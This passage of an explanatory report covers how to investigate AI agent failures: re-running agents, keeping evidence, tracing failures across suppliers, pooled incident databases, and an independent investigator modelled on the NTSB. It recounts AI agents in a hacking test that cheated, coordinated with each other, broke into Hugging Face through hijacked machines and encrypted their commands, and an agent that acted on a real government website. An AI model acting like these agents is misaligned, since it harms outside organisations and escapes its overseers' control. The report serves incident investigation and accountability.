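Websites and tools change too. The shop's order record now contains an extra line for the second refund. If the investigator reruns the agent on the original complaint, the harness will still cut the record at eight lines, and the shop may refund the chair a third time. She needs a copy of the shop's systems that can't send real money.

A temporary fault is harder to reproduce. Anthropic's model searched for the real visa website because a practice copy of the form failed to load. If the copy loads in the re-run, the model will probably fill it in as intended, and the investigator will see no sign of the original problem.

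When agents communicate, each one is part of the others' environment. In July, two of OpenAI's agents had the same hacking task. The first found no message board and started one. The second arrived about ten hours later and, according to METR, the first gave it a file of research on cheating. The second agent then organised hundreds of others. An investigator who re-ran the second agent on an empty server would be studying a quite different situation. She could give it the old messages, but if it replied differently, the other agents' recorded answers would no longer fit the conversation.

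The model may also have changed. A provider can update or withdraw the model behind a service. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The OpenAI agents that left the first notes in May were in training, so the exact model behind a given note still exists only if OpenAI saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that stage.

### A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs

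For many purposes an investigator doesn't need an exact repeat. She can run the agent many times and count how often it fails. This works well for common failures and badly for rare ones.

If a failure happens with probability *p* in each run, and the runs don't affect each other, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure again at least once, the number of re-runs *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*, the chance of failure in each run. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, *n* is about 30,000, because 10,000 re-runs give only a 63% chance. Those 30,000 runs cost $1,500 at five cents each, but $3 million for a long hacking test at $100 a run.

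Seeing the failure once doesn't explain it. To test a possible cause, the investigator has to remove it and check whether failures become less common. The last column of the table shows how many runs she needs with the suspected cause and how many without it, if removing it halves the failure rate. With that many runs, she has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

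| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs of each version to detect a halved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | about 430 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 470,000 |

Some real failures have been about this rare. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests amount to about one in 47,000 runs, although the tests differed, so the average is a poor estimate of the rate in any one of them. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, describes a single test in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had invented a company name for the test without realising that the name matched a real web domain. Models considered attacking the real site in only a small fraction of cases. Someone who re-ran the test five times would probably have seen nothing wrong and might have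 cleared a test that was pointing models at a real organisation.

Even 30,000 re-runs without a failure would leave two possible explanations. The investigator may have been unlucky, which happens 5% of the time if the true failure rate is one in 10,000. Or the re-runs may lack a condition that was present in the original run, such as a website being down.

### Starting from the moment before

An investigator can avoid most of this work by starting late in the run. She loads the saved model and gives it the recorded transcript up to a chosen point, including every tool result exactly as the model received it. The model can then continue from there as many times as she likes. She doesn't need to reproduce the original rounding or random draws, because the recorded text already contains their effects.

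Suppose the harness shortens the order record in one complaint out of 10,000, hiding an earlier refund, and the model then nearly always pays a second one. An investigator who reruns the agent from the original complaint, with an ordinary order record, might never see the failure. If she instead starts just after the shortened record arrived, she will see it almost every time, and a few dozen runs will be enough.

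She can then change one thing and compare the results. In this invented example, she changes the order record and runs the shop's agent 1,000 times with each version.

| What the model receives | Runs in which it asks for the second refund |
|---|---|
| The first eight lines, as in the original run | 985 |
| All eleven lines | 20 |
| The first eight lines and a note that three are missing | 140 |

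The first two rows are good evidence that the cut caused the second refund. The third row suggests a partial repair, since the note prevents most of the bad requests without sending long records to the model. Reading the original transcript could not have provided these figures.

She can test the model's written reasoning the same way, by deleting a sentence and checking whether the next action changes. Unlike the pilots in the Hudson flight simulations, the model has no memory of how the first run ended, unless its input reveals it.

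An investigator can reuse recorded tool results only while the agent keeps making the same calls. If it gets all eleven lines and decides to look up the customer's payment history, the transcript contains no answer. The investigator has to connect a copy of the payment system or write a plausible answer herself. After a few such steps, she is studying a partly invented run. Short continuations are therefore more convincing than long ones, and a single decision is easier to test than an attack that lasted for days.

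### What repeated runs show about causes

If one change makes a failure much rarer while everything else stays the same, that change affects how often the failure happens in that situation. A controlled experiment like this gives much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation. But it shows what tends to happen, and an investigator may need to know what caused one particular failure.

Suppose a misleading sentence in a document raises an agent's failure rate from 10% to 30%. The company should remove the sentence, but it may not have caused a particular failure. Assuming the sentence never prevents a failure, about 10 of every 30 failures that occur with it present would have happened anyway, so the chance that it caused this one is about two-thirds. More re-runs would make the two percentages more precise, but the answer would still be a probability.

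A failure can also have several necessary causes. In the refund example, the shop could have prevented the second payment by sending the full record, or by having the payment service reject a second refund on the same order. The investigator could show by experiment that either change works. But she would have to interview people and read their documents to learn whether the harness's supplier or the shop should have made the change, and why somebody had chosen a limit of eight lines.

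Re-running a finished model doesn't show how training produced its behaviour. An investigator with saved checkpoints can find roughly when a behaviour first appeared during training. To show which part of the training produced it, a developer might have to train the model again without that part, which costs far more than re-running a task such as a refund. A model may also behave differently if it detects that the re-run is a test, so the investigator has to reproduce the original environment closely enough to avoid detection.

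### The model that investigators could not run

Repeated runs would have been valuable after the Hugging Face break-in. METR concluded from the transcripts that impossible tasks had pushed the agents towards cheating. The hacking test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the permitted way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these. The explanation is plausible, and a direct test would be simple to design. Researchers would give the same model 1,000 solvable tasks and 1,000 impossible ones, with the same instructions, and count how often it tried to cheat on each kind.

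The investigators couldn't do this with the research model behind most of the attack, because they had no way to query it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and experiments on it could have been informative, but the two models might have responded differently to the same task.

Experiments could also address other questions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. The investigation's agreed scope excluded the influence of training. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a transcript of what they did cannot show.

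There are good reasons to restrict access to a model whose agents have just broken into another company. To repeat the attack, an investigator has to give the model the same opportunities without a real target, which requires a convincing copy of the package server, the message board and at least part of Hugging Face. The copy also has to contain agents that escaped the original environment. This is much more work than re-running a refund with a fake payment service, and the people best placed to do it work for the company under investigation.

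### What companies need to preserve

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA that defined control incidents, includes evidence among its ten practices. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

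According to the National Law Review, the agencies' advice to preserve the model and its environment covers both the weights and intermediate checkpoints, as far as an investigation requires. The Vanguard USA adds that the environments include those for training, testing and deployment. The agencies also ask for time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did. A company that follows this advice would have most of the material for a re-run, but would still have to decide who may use it.

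The sources of variation require different records, and no single organisation necessarily holds them all.

| Source of variation | What someone has to save | Who can usually save it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The random seed and the temperature | The company that hosts the model |
| Rounding | Chip type and software version, with the order of addition fixed during the original run | The company that hosts the model |
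| Websites and tools | Every tool result as the model received it, and a copy of the environment | The operator of the harness |
| Other agents | Their messages, in order of arrival | The operator, if the messages pass through its systems |
| Changes to the model | The weights, including checkpoints from training | The developer |

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, because an agent can't leave anything behind in an environment that the operator destroys after each run. But destroying the environment also destroys evidence, which the agencies recommend preserving. To follow both recommendations, the operator has to copy the environment before destroying it, either after every run or only when something looks wrong. The second option requires fewer copies, but it fails when nobody notices the problem until weeks later, as happened with the false murder tip.

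The guidance also suggests that before a company restarts its agents, it check that stronger controls would have caught the incident by "replaying the incident trajectory", in the National Law Review's words. A company could do this without rerunning the agents, by feeding the recorded actions to its new monitor and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. That is a sensible minimum, but it only tests the monitor against what the agents did last time, and they may act differently next time. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a new message board within days of losing the old one. To find out how agents will respond to a new obstacle, a company has to run them against it.

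MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its log management guide to cover changes over a model's life, the origin of data and models, and forensic evidence. The workshop report also stresses keeping detailed records of deployed models, data sources, supporting infrastructure and dependencies on other companies.

Those dependencies matter most to small firms. The furniture shop can save its prompts, its harness version and every tool result, but if it rents its model, it can't save the weights. It could ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep each version for a year after withdrawing it and to run it on request. Without such a contract, if the refund is disputed two years later, the shop may have to rely on playback or on a newer model that might never have made the mistake.

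## Many firms running on the same agent software

The furniture shop rents its model, buys its harness from a software supplier and takes payments through another company. Many firms that use agents depend on others in this way, which makes failures harder to investigate for two separate reasons. Several organisations each hold only part of the record of a single failure. A fault in shared software can also cause failures at many firms, each of which sees only its own.

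The organisations involved in a single failure have to combine different kinds of record to reconstruct it, whereas unrelated firms have to compare records of the same kind to discover a fault they share. A shop with a perfect record of its own agent's run still wouldn't know that 39 other shops had paid a refund twice that month.

### Who holds which part of the record

The shop keeps the transcript of the second refund. The model's developer has the weights and knows how it trained them. The hosting company, which may be a different firm, knows which version of the model ran and on which chips. The harness supplier has the source code with the eight-line limit, and perhaps the emails in which somebody chose that limit. The payment service has the list of refunds.

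An airliner also contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, but its flight data recorder stores readings from the engines, controls and sensors together, timed by one clock. Agents have no equivalent recorder for every layer of the stack. An investigator has to ask each company for its records and work out which entries describe the same action.

An investigator may not know which companies to ask for records. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held a large part of the record of the same attack, but for several days neither knew the other was involved.

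Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events by the time it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It knew that AI agents had broken in and how, but not which model they ran on. It suggested a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an openly available model with no restrictions. Neither was right, because most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but could not name a suspect.

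On 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from logs on a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and matched them with its own. An AI model then deciphered most of the commands that the agents had cut up and encrypted.

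This was impressive work, but it depended on logs that Hugging Face had no reason to expect. It also left basic questions open, such as how many agents were involved. The summary describes the attacker as a single agent, whereas METR, which had OpenAI's transcripts, counted about 700. OpenAI had the records that could settle such questions, but until 20 July it didn't know that they described the attack on Hugging Face.

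### How the two companies matched their records

The match took four days, from 16 to 20 July:

1. After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI dates this to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, working from a talk by OpenAI, puts it on 16 July.
2. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity around its internal package server. Its staff found that agents had used a file from an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to attack the server. They traced the file to a single account where the agents kept their tools and stolen data.
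3. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too. The storage account and the server name made a coincidence very unlikely.

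OpenAI had called Hugging Face to get credentials replaced. It realised only through that contact that both companies were investigating the same attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. If OpenAI had deleted the files without calling, the two companies might have gone on investigating separately for longer.

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July contained no account names or server names that other companies could look up in their own logs, although security teams often share such details after an attack. With the name of the Organization 1 account, OpenAI might have found a match more easily that week, without waiting for a new alert. But publishing an account name can warn an attacker and embarrass an innocent owner, so companies often share these details privately, which works only if they know whom to tell.

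Even after 20 July, the public got the story in pieces. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face's reconstruction mentioned a package server without naming the product. A day later, OpenAI identified it as JFrog's Artifactory. The same day, the press reported Modal's part in the attack. Hugging Face then corrected its account to make clear that the agents had broken into a customer's application, not Modal itself. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts at four outside services, so at least four more organisations may have held relevant logs.

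### What agent identifiers would have changed

A unique identifier for each running copy of an agent, similar to a car's number plate, would have saved much of this investigative work. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose such identifiers in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Each could link to information about the agent and to the person or company responsible for it.

Existing identifiers are not enough. The access token an agent uses for one service can't identify it to another, so the two services have no common name for the agent. The token also doesn't link a subagent to the agent that started it. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one.

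An identifier doesn't have to reveal its owner to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it when there is good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

If every request from OpenAI's agents had carried such an identifier, Hugging Face could have traced the attack to OpenAI by 13 July, a week before the companies made the connection. But the agents reached Hugging Face by a route that OpenAI hadn't approved, through the package server, a stranger's application and other people's accounts. A harness can attach an identifier to the tool calls that pass through it, but not to commands that a hijacked machine sends later.

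OpenAI could have attached the identifier at the edge of its network instead. The identifier would then have appeared in the logs of the first outside machine the agents contacted. Hugging Face retrieved logs from one such machine, so it might still have found the identifier, though later and with more effort.

Identifiers would have helped only in some cases inside OpenAI. Many of its agents shared a credential for the package server in May and June, so the credential could not show which agent had left a note. Separate credentials would have fixed that. But according to Willison, the message board that agents built in July used a part of the server that required no credentials.

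Identifiers therefore work best for agents that stay on approved routes, including agents that make honest mistakes. When Anthropic's model submitted visa applications to the real State Department website, the department could have learned at once from an identifier that a test had gone wrong. Websites can't easily require identifiers, though. Chan and colleagues point out that ordinary programs don't have them, so a service that turned away every visitor without one would block many harmless programs. They also warn that attackers could steal identifiers, or use leaked activity records to pick out valuable agents as targets.

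### One fault at many firms

Suppose the supplier of the agent software releases an update that cuts long order records to eight lines, and 2,000 shops install it. Most orders are short, so nothing usually goes wrong. Over the next month, 40 shops each pay one refund twice. Each shop has a full transcript of its own case and may conclude that the model made a mistake or that the shop's settings were wrong. No shop has a particular reason to suspect the update.

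Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning several failures that look separate but come from one shared fault. They worry about it most with backup equipment. If a power station's two pumps came from the same faulty batch, they protect it much less than two pumps that fail independently.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect. Let *p* be the probability that one firm's agent fails in a given period, and *β* the share of those failures that come from a cause both firms have in common. The probability that two firms both fail is

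*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both firms fail, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, for a total of about 0.0001. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The shared cause therefore makes a joint failure about 100 times more likely, even though it accounts for only one in ten of each firm's failures.

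The ratio is roughly *β* divided by *p*, so it grows as individual agents become more reliable. If *p* falls to 0.0001 and *β* stays the same, a joint failure is about 1,000 times more likely than under independence. Each firm fails with probability *p* whatever the value of *β*, so a firm can't estimate the shared part from its own failure rate, however good its logs are.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits every firm in the same period. The faulty update does harm only when a shop has a long order with an earlier refund near the end, so the shops would fail on different days and most would not fail at all. Nobody has measured *β* for agents, and its value would depend on whether the firms share a harness, a model or a payment service.

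### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Research on language models suggests that when a firm uses a different model from its competitors, it avoids fewer shared faults than one would expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the errors of 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 on a set of CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so firms that each choose the best available model may be increasing their shared risk.

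A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between the two models. A firm that buys from two suppliers as a precaution may therefore get nearly the same model from both.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training.

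These correlations are less alarming than they sound, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw beyond ignorance. The leaderboard result is better evidence of shared flaws because it counts cases in which two models made the same specific mistake.

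Both studies tested models on questions rather than agents at work, and both include models that are now old. They give good reason to doubt that different models fail independently, but no value of *β* for two firms' agents.

A fault in one supplier's service has a more direct effect. In August and early September 2025, three faults at Anthropic intermittently made its Claude models give worse answers. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

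A programmer whose agent wrote bad code that month could not connect it to a server fault, since coding agents write bad code on ordinary days too. A supplier is in the best position to notice a shared fault, but it may still miss one. Only Anthropic could compare customers, and it took weeks to find the causes. Its own tests had not caught the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic later explained that the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

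### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Airlines also fly many aircraft of the same design, and flight recorders have helped investigators find design faults. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case, and it shows how much a recorder can help find such a fault.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the flight data recorder within days. It showed that the two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air disagreed by about 20 degrees, and that something had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. It also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, when the same thing had happened and the crew had managed to land.

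An investigator with only this record might have blamed the sensor, the workshop that had calibrated it badly or the airline's maintenance, all of which contributed. But the recorder could not show how many other aircraft would do the same. Investigators needed Boeing's design documents for that, which showed that the MCAS software in every 737 MAX could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

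On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to all operators of an aircraft type. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond, but did not require Boeing to change the software or airlines to stop flying the aircraft. In an internal analysis that December, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

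On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the type the next day and the United States two days after that. The United States acted before investigators had read the recorders, based on wreckage evidence and satellite tracking that showed the two aircraft had moved in a similar way. When investigators read the recorders, they found the same pattern of a faulty sensor reading and repeated nose-down commands. In November 2020, another directive required new software that compares both sensors, along with other changes, before the aircraft could fly again in the United States.

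The recorders showed what had happened on two aircraft. Regulators could apply that finding to the nearly 400 that airlines were flying because of two other institutions, the type certificate and the airworthiness directive. A regulator approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must define the design in detail, and each aircraft must conform to it, so everyone can tell which aircraft share a feature. An airworthiness directive then requires every operator to act on what one operator's accident revealed.

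Neither institution prevented the second crash. Regulators had certified a design with a dangerous flaw, and their first directive was too weak. But they never had to work out whether the two airlines were using the same product, or who else was using it.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the same design | The type certificate defines it | No certificate covers the whole stack, and suppliers may change parts of it without notice |
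| Who uses it | National registers list every aircraft | Suppliers know the customers of hosted services, but not everyone who runs a downloaded model |
| How others learn of a fault | The regulator publishes a directive | The supplier may publish a notice |
| Who has to act | Every operator under the regulator's authority | Usually each firm decides for itself |

Agents therefore lack both a type certificate and an equivalent of the airworthiness directive, though software companies have partial substitutes. After the July attack, JFrog released a new version of Artifactory. Willison (2026) pointed out on 28 July that its release notes list eight vulnerabilities. Any company that runs its own copy can compare version numbers and install the update, but JFrog can't force it to.

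The supplier of a hosted service can correct a fault for all its customers in an afternoon, while refitting a fleet of aircraft takes months or years. But if the supplier doesn't tell customers about the fix, they won't know to check their earlier runs. The 40 shops would stop paying refunds twice but would never look for the money they had already lost.

### How pooled reports can reveal a shared fault

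Air crashes are so rare and conspicuous that two similar ones in five months were enough to ground a fleet. Most agent failures are more like side effects of medicines. A doctor who sees one patient with a rash can't tell whether a new drug caused it, because patients get rashes for many reasons. Regulators therefore collect reports from many doctors and drug companies in one database and look for drugs and symptoms that appear together unusually often.

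A common method, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the share for all other drugs. The same calculation works for agents. Suppose firms have pooled 2,000 reports of agent failures, and 400 of them involve the shop's harness.

| | Duplicate payment | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's harness | 40 | 360 | 400 |
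| All other harnesses | 32 | 1,568 | 1,600 |

Duplicate payments make up 40 of the 400 reports about the shop's harness (10%) and 32 of the 1,600 reports about the other harnesses (2%). The PRR is 10% divided by 2%, which is 5.

One widely used rule treats a result as worth investigating if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how surprising the difference would be if it were due to chance, is at least 4. Here the chi-squared statistic is about 57. The harness is worth investigating, even though each of the 40 shops reported only one mistake.

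The method doesn't require anyone to know how many runs the agents made, which is a great advantage because hardly anyone outside the suppliers has that figure. For the same reason, it can't show how often the harness fails. Other things can distort it too:

- If the shop's harness also crashes a lot and its users file 1,000 extra reports about that, duplicate payments fall to 40 out of 1,400 and the PRR drops to 1.4. The fault is as bad as before, but the signal has disappeared.
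- If a newspaper writes about duplicate refunds at shops that use this harness, their owners will check for them and report more. The PRR will rise although the harness hasn't changed.
- If the fault lies in a model that every harness uses, duplicate payments may be equally common in all the reports and the PRR will be about 1. The database has to record the model as well, so that somebody can repeat the calculation for each layer of the stack.

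A high PRR is only a reason to investigate. Someone still has to read the transcripts and re-run the agent with a longer limit to find out whether the harness causes the duplicate payments.

Pooling also depends on everyone describing failures the same way. Drug regulators use standard names for medicines and a shared medical dictionary for side effects, so that a search for one condition finds reports from different doctors. An agent report would need the names and versions of the model, harness and tools, along with the hosting company, the date and a failure type from an agreed list. It would also need a way to identify duplicates, because the shop, the harness supplier and the payment service might all report the same refund. The shop's name could stay confidential.

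Matias and Zhang find that no standards exist for AI incidents, and they want reports from the whole supply chain, not just model developers. When a company downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the developer doesn't see what goes wrong. It is a separate question whether anyone could require all these firms to contribute.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The nearest thing to a shared database of agent failures appeared in September 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 events and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they gave each remaining record a permanent number, a link to a source and a supporting quotation.

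The registry separates actual harm from harm that somebody showed to be possible. Of its records, 285 come from researchers who reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved actual harm. It also marks missing information as unknown. Comparing the registry with safety tests reveals gaps in the tests. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for agents, begin with an attacker's instruction, while 92 of the registry's records involve failures with no attacker.

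It can't do the job of a drug safety database, and its creators don't claim that it can.

| What pooled detection needs | What the registry offers |
|---|---|
| A separate report from each affected firm | One record per event, however many victims it had |
| Small, routine failures | Failures and weaknesses that somebody made public |
| The product and version at each layer of the stack | The vendor and the type of system, with the agent's tool access unknown in all 487 records |
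| An agreed list of failure types | Shared categories for the type of system, the trigger and the outcome |
| A way to remove duplicates | Documented rules for merging reports |

The choice of sources would also distort any ratio. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 75 come mainly from one independent research website, and none of those involved actual harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share with actual harm from 24% to 31%. A supplier that this researcher studied would look much worse in a PRR than one he did not study. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise against using the counts to rank suppliers or estimate risk. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

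A pooled database could usefully start from the registry's categories and merging rules, but it would have to collect a different kind of report. A shop that had paid one refund twice would have no reason to announce the mistake, so the shop wouldn't appear in the registry. The 40 shops would probably appear there as a single record, and only after somebody had found the fault.

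## No permanent independent investigator

Forty shops, a harness supplier, a model developer and a payment service each hold part of the evidence about the duplicate refunds, and no permanent body has the job of collecting it. A court could order the companies to hand over records, but somebody would have to sue first, and the shops don't yet know that the same fault affects them all.

After an air crash, a government agency takes the recorders, reads them and publishes what it finds, even if the airline and the manufacturer would rather it didn't. One argument against the flight-recorder comparison is that recorders improve safety largely because of this agency. A company that keeps better logs of its AI agents will know more about its own failures, but it will still decide who else sees the logs, which parts they see and when, so other companies may learn nothing from those failures.

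Companies can learn from their records without an official investigator. Airlines change their procedures after studying data from ordinary flights, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after studying its own incident. The lack of an independent investigator matters more when the evidence would embarrass the company that holds it, or when the people who most need the lesson work somewhere else.

### What the NTSB can do

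The National Transportation Safety Board has about 400 staff and five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It belonged to the Department of Transportation until 1975, when Congress separated them so that the board could criticise the department freely. Bloomberg Law's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the board's chair blamed inaction by government agencies, among other failures, for the collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner that had killed 67 people near Washington a year earlier. But the board's independence has limits. In May 2025 President Trump removed one of its members, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

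Even before any investigator arrives, the airline has to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and every record about the flight, including its own internal documents, until the board takes or releases them. The airline may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. Investigators can enter premises, copy records and test parts. The board can also subpoena documents and testimony, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas.

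Investigators with subpoena power still can't obtain a record that nobody made. After a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel and closed it without its four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the work. Two months after the accident, the board's chair complained to the Senate that Boeing had not named the team's workers. Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards.

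The board can't employ an expert on every part of every aircraft, so it invites the companies involved to join the investigation as parties. A party lends its engineers, who work under the board's direction and help establish the facts. It may not send lawyers or insurers, must keep the evidence confidential, and has no vote on the conclusions. When Boeing gave reporters details of the Alaska Airlines investigation in June 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to the evidence and said it would subpoena any records it still needed.

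Two investigations involving Tesla show how an independent investigator might work for AI agents. In 2016 a driver died in Florida while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Only Tesla's software could turn the data stored in the car into readable values, so the National Transportation Safety Board had to rely on the company whose product it was investigating. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from another investigation because Tesla had published details that the board hadn't yet checked. The board lost Tesla's voluntary help but kept its legal power to demand evidence.

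The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month. It later releases the facts it has gathered, and then a final report with the probable cause and recommendations. It can't order anyone to follow the recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. The board never releases cockpit voice recordings, only a transcript of the relevant parts.

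A US statute bars lawyers from using the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. They can still use the investigators' factual reports. A passenger's family can therefore show the court how fast the aircraft was descending, but can't use the board's opinion about why.

International rules also separate safety from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability", and any proceedings about blame must be separate. The annex normally gives the lead to the country where the accident happened, and the countries that built, registered and operated the aircraft send representatives. Indonesia led the Lion Air investigation, and the NTSB took part on behalf of the United States. No treaty determined who should investigate when an agent got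 into Australia's Medicare portal.

### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no legal powers, so they had to negotiate their inquiry with OpenAI. On 29 July 2026 the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
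4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already suggested for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

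METR took no payment. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice because its first sets of data were incomplete. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the scope and terms of the inquiry. If it removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe the gap, the investigators could warn readers at the top of the report. They reported no such dispute. OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model, to protect its intellectual property. It also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone.

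Shortly before the agreement, METR had listed what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which is a fair standard for judging what the investigators received.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents |
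| Complete transcripts, or copies of the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR nevertheless considers the exercise an "excellent precedent". It values OpenAI's decision to bring in outsiders while the company was still investigating, and its researchers found the OpenAI staff they met forthcoming. The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues that the public learned an unusual amount about the incident because outsiders could examine it, and that such reviews should become routine after major failures.

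Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, objected in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs (Casar, 2026). He also criticised the narrow range of dates and listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether it had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and what became of the data that the agents took.

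Releasing all the logs would have been unwise, since they contained working passwords and attack methods, and the NTSB doesn't release everything it collects either. Casar's complaint about the dates is stronger. An investigator with a subpoena could have demanded the storage OpenAI preserved from the old package server, instead of relying on the company's assurances about the earlier messages.

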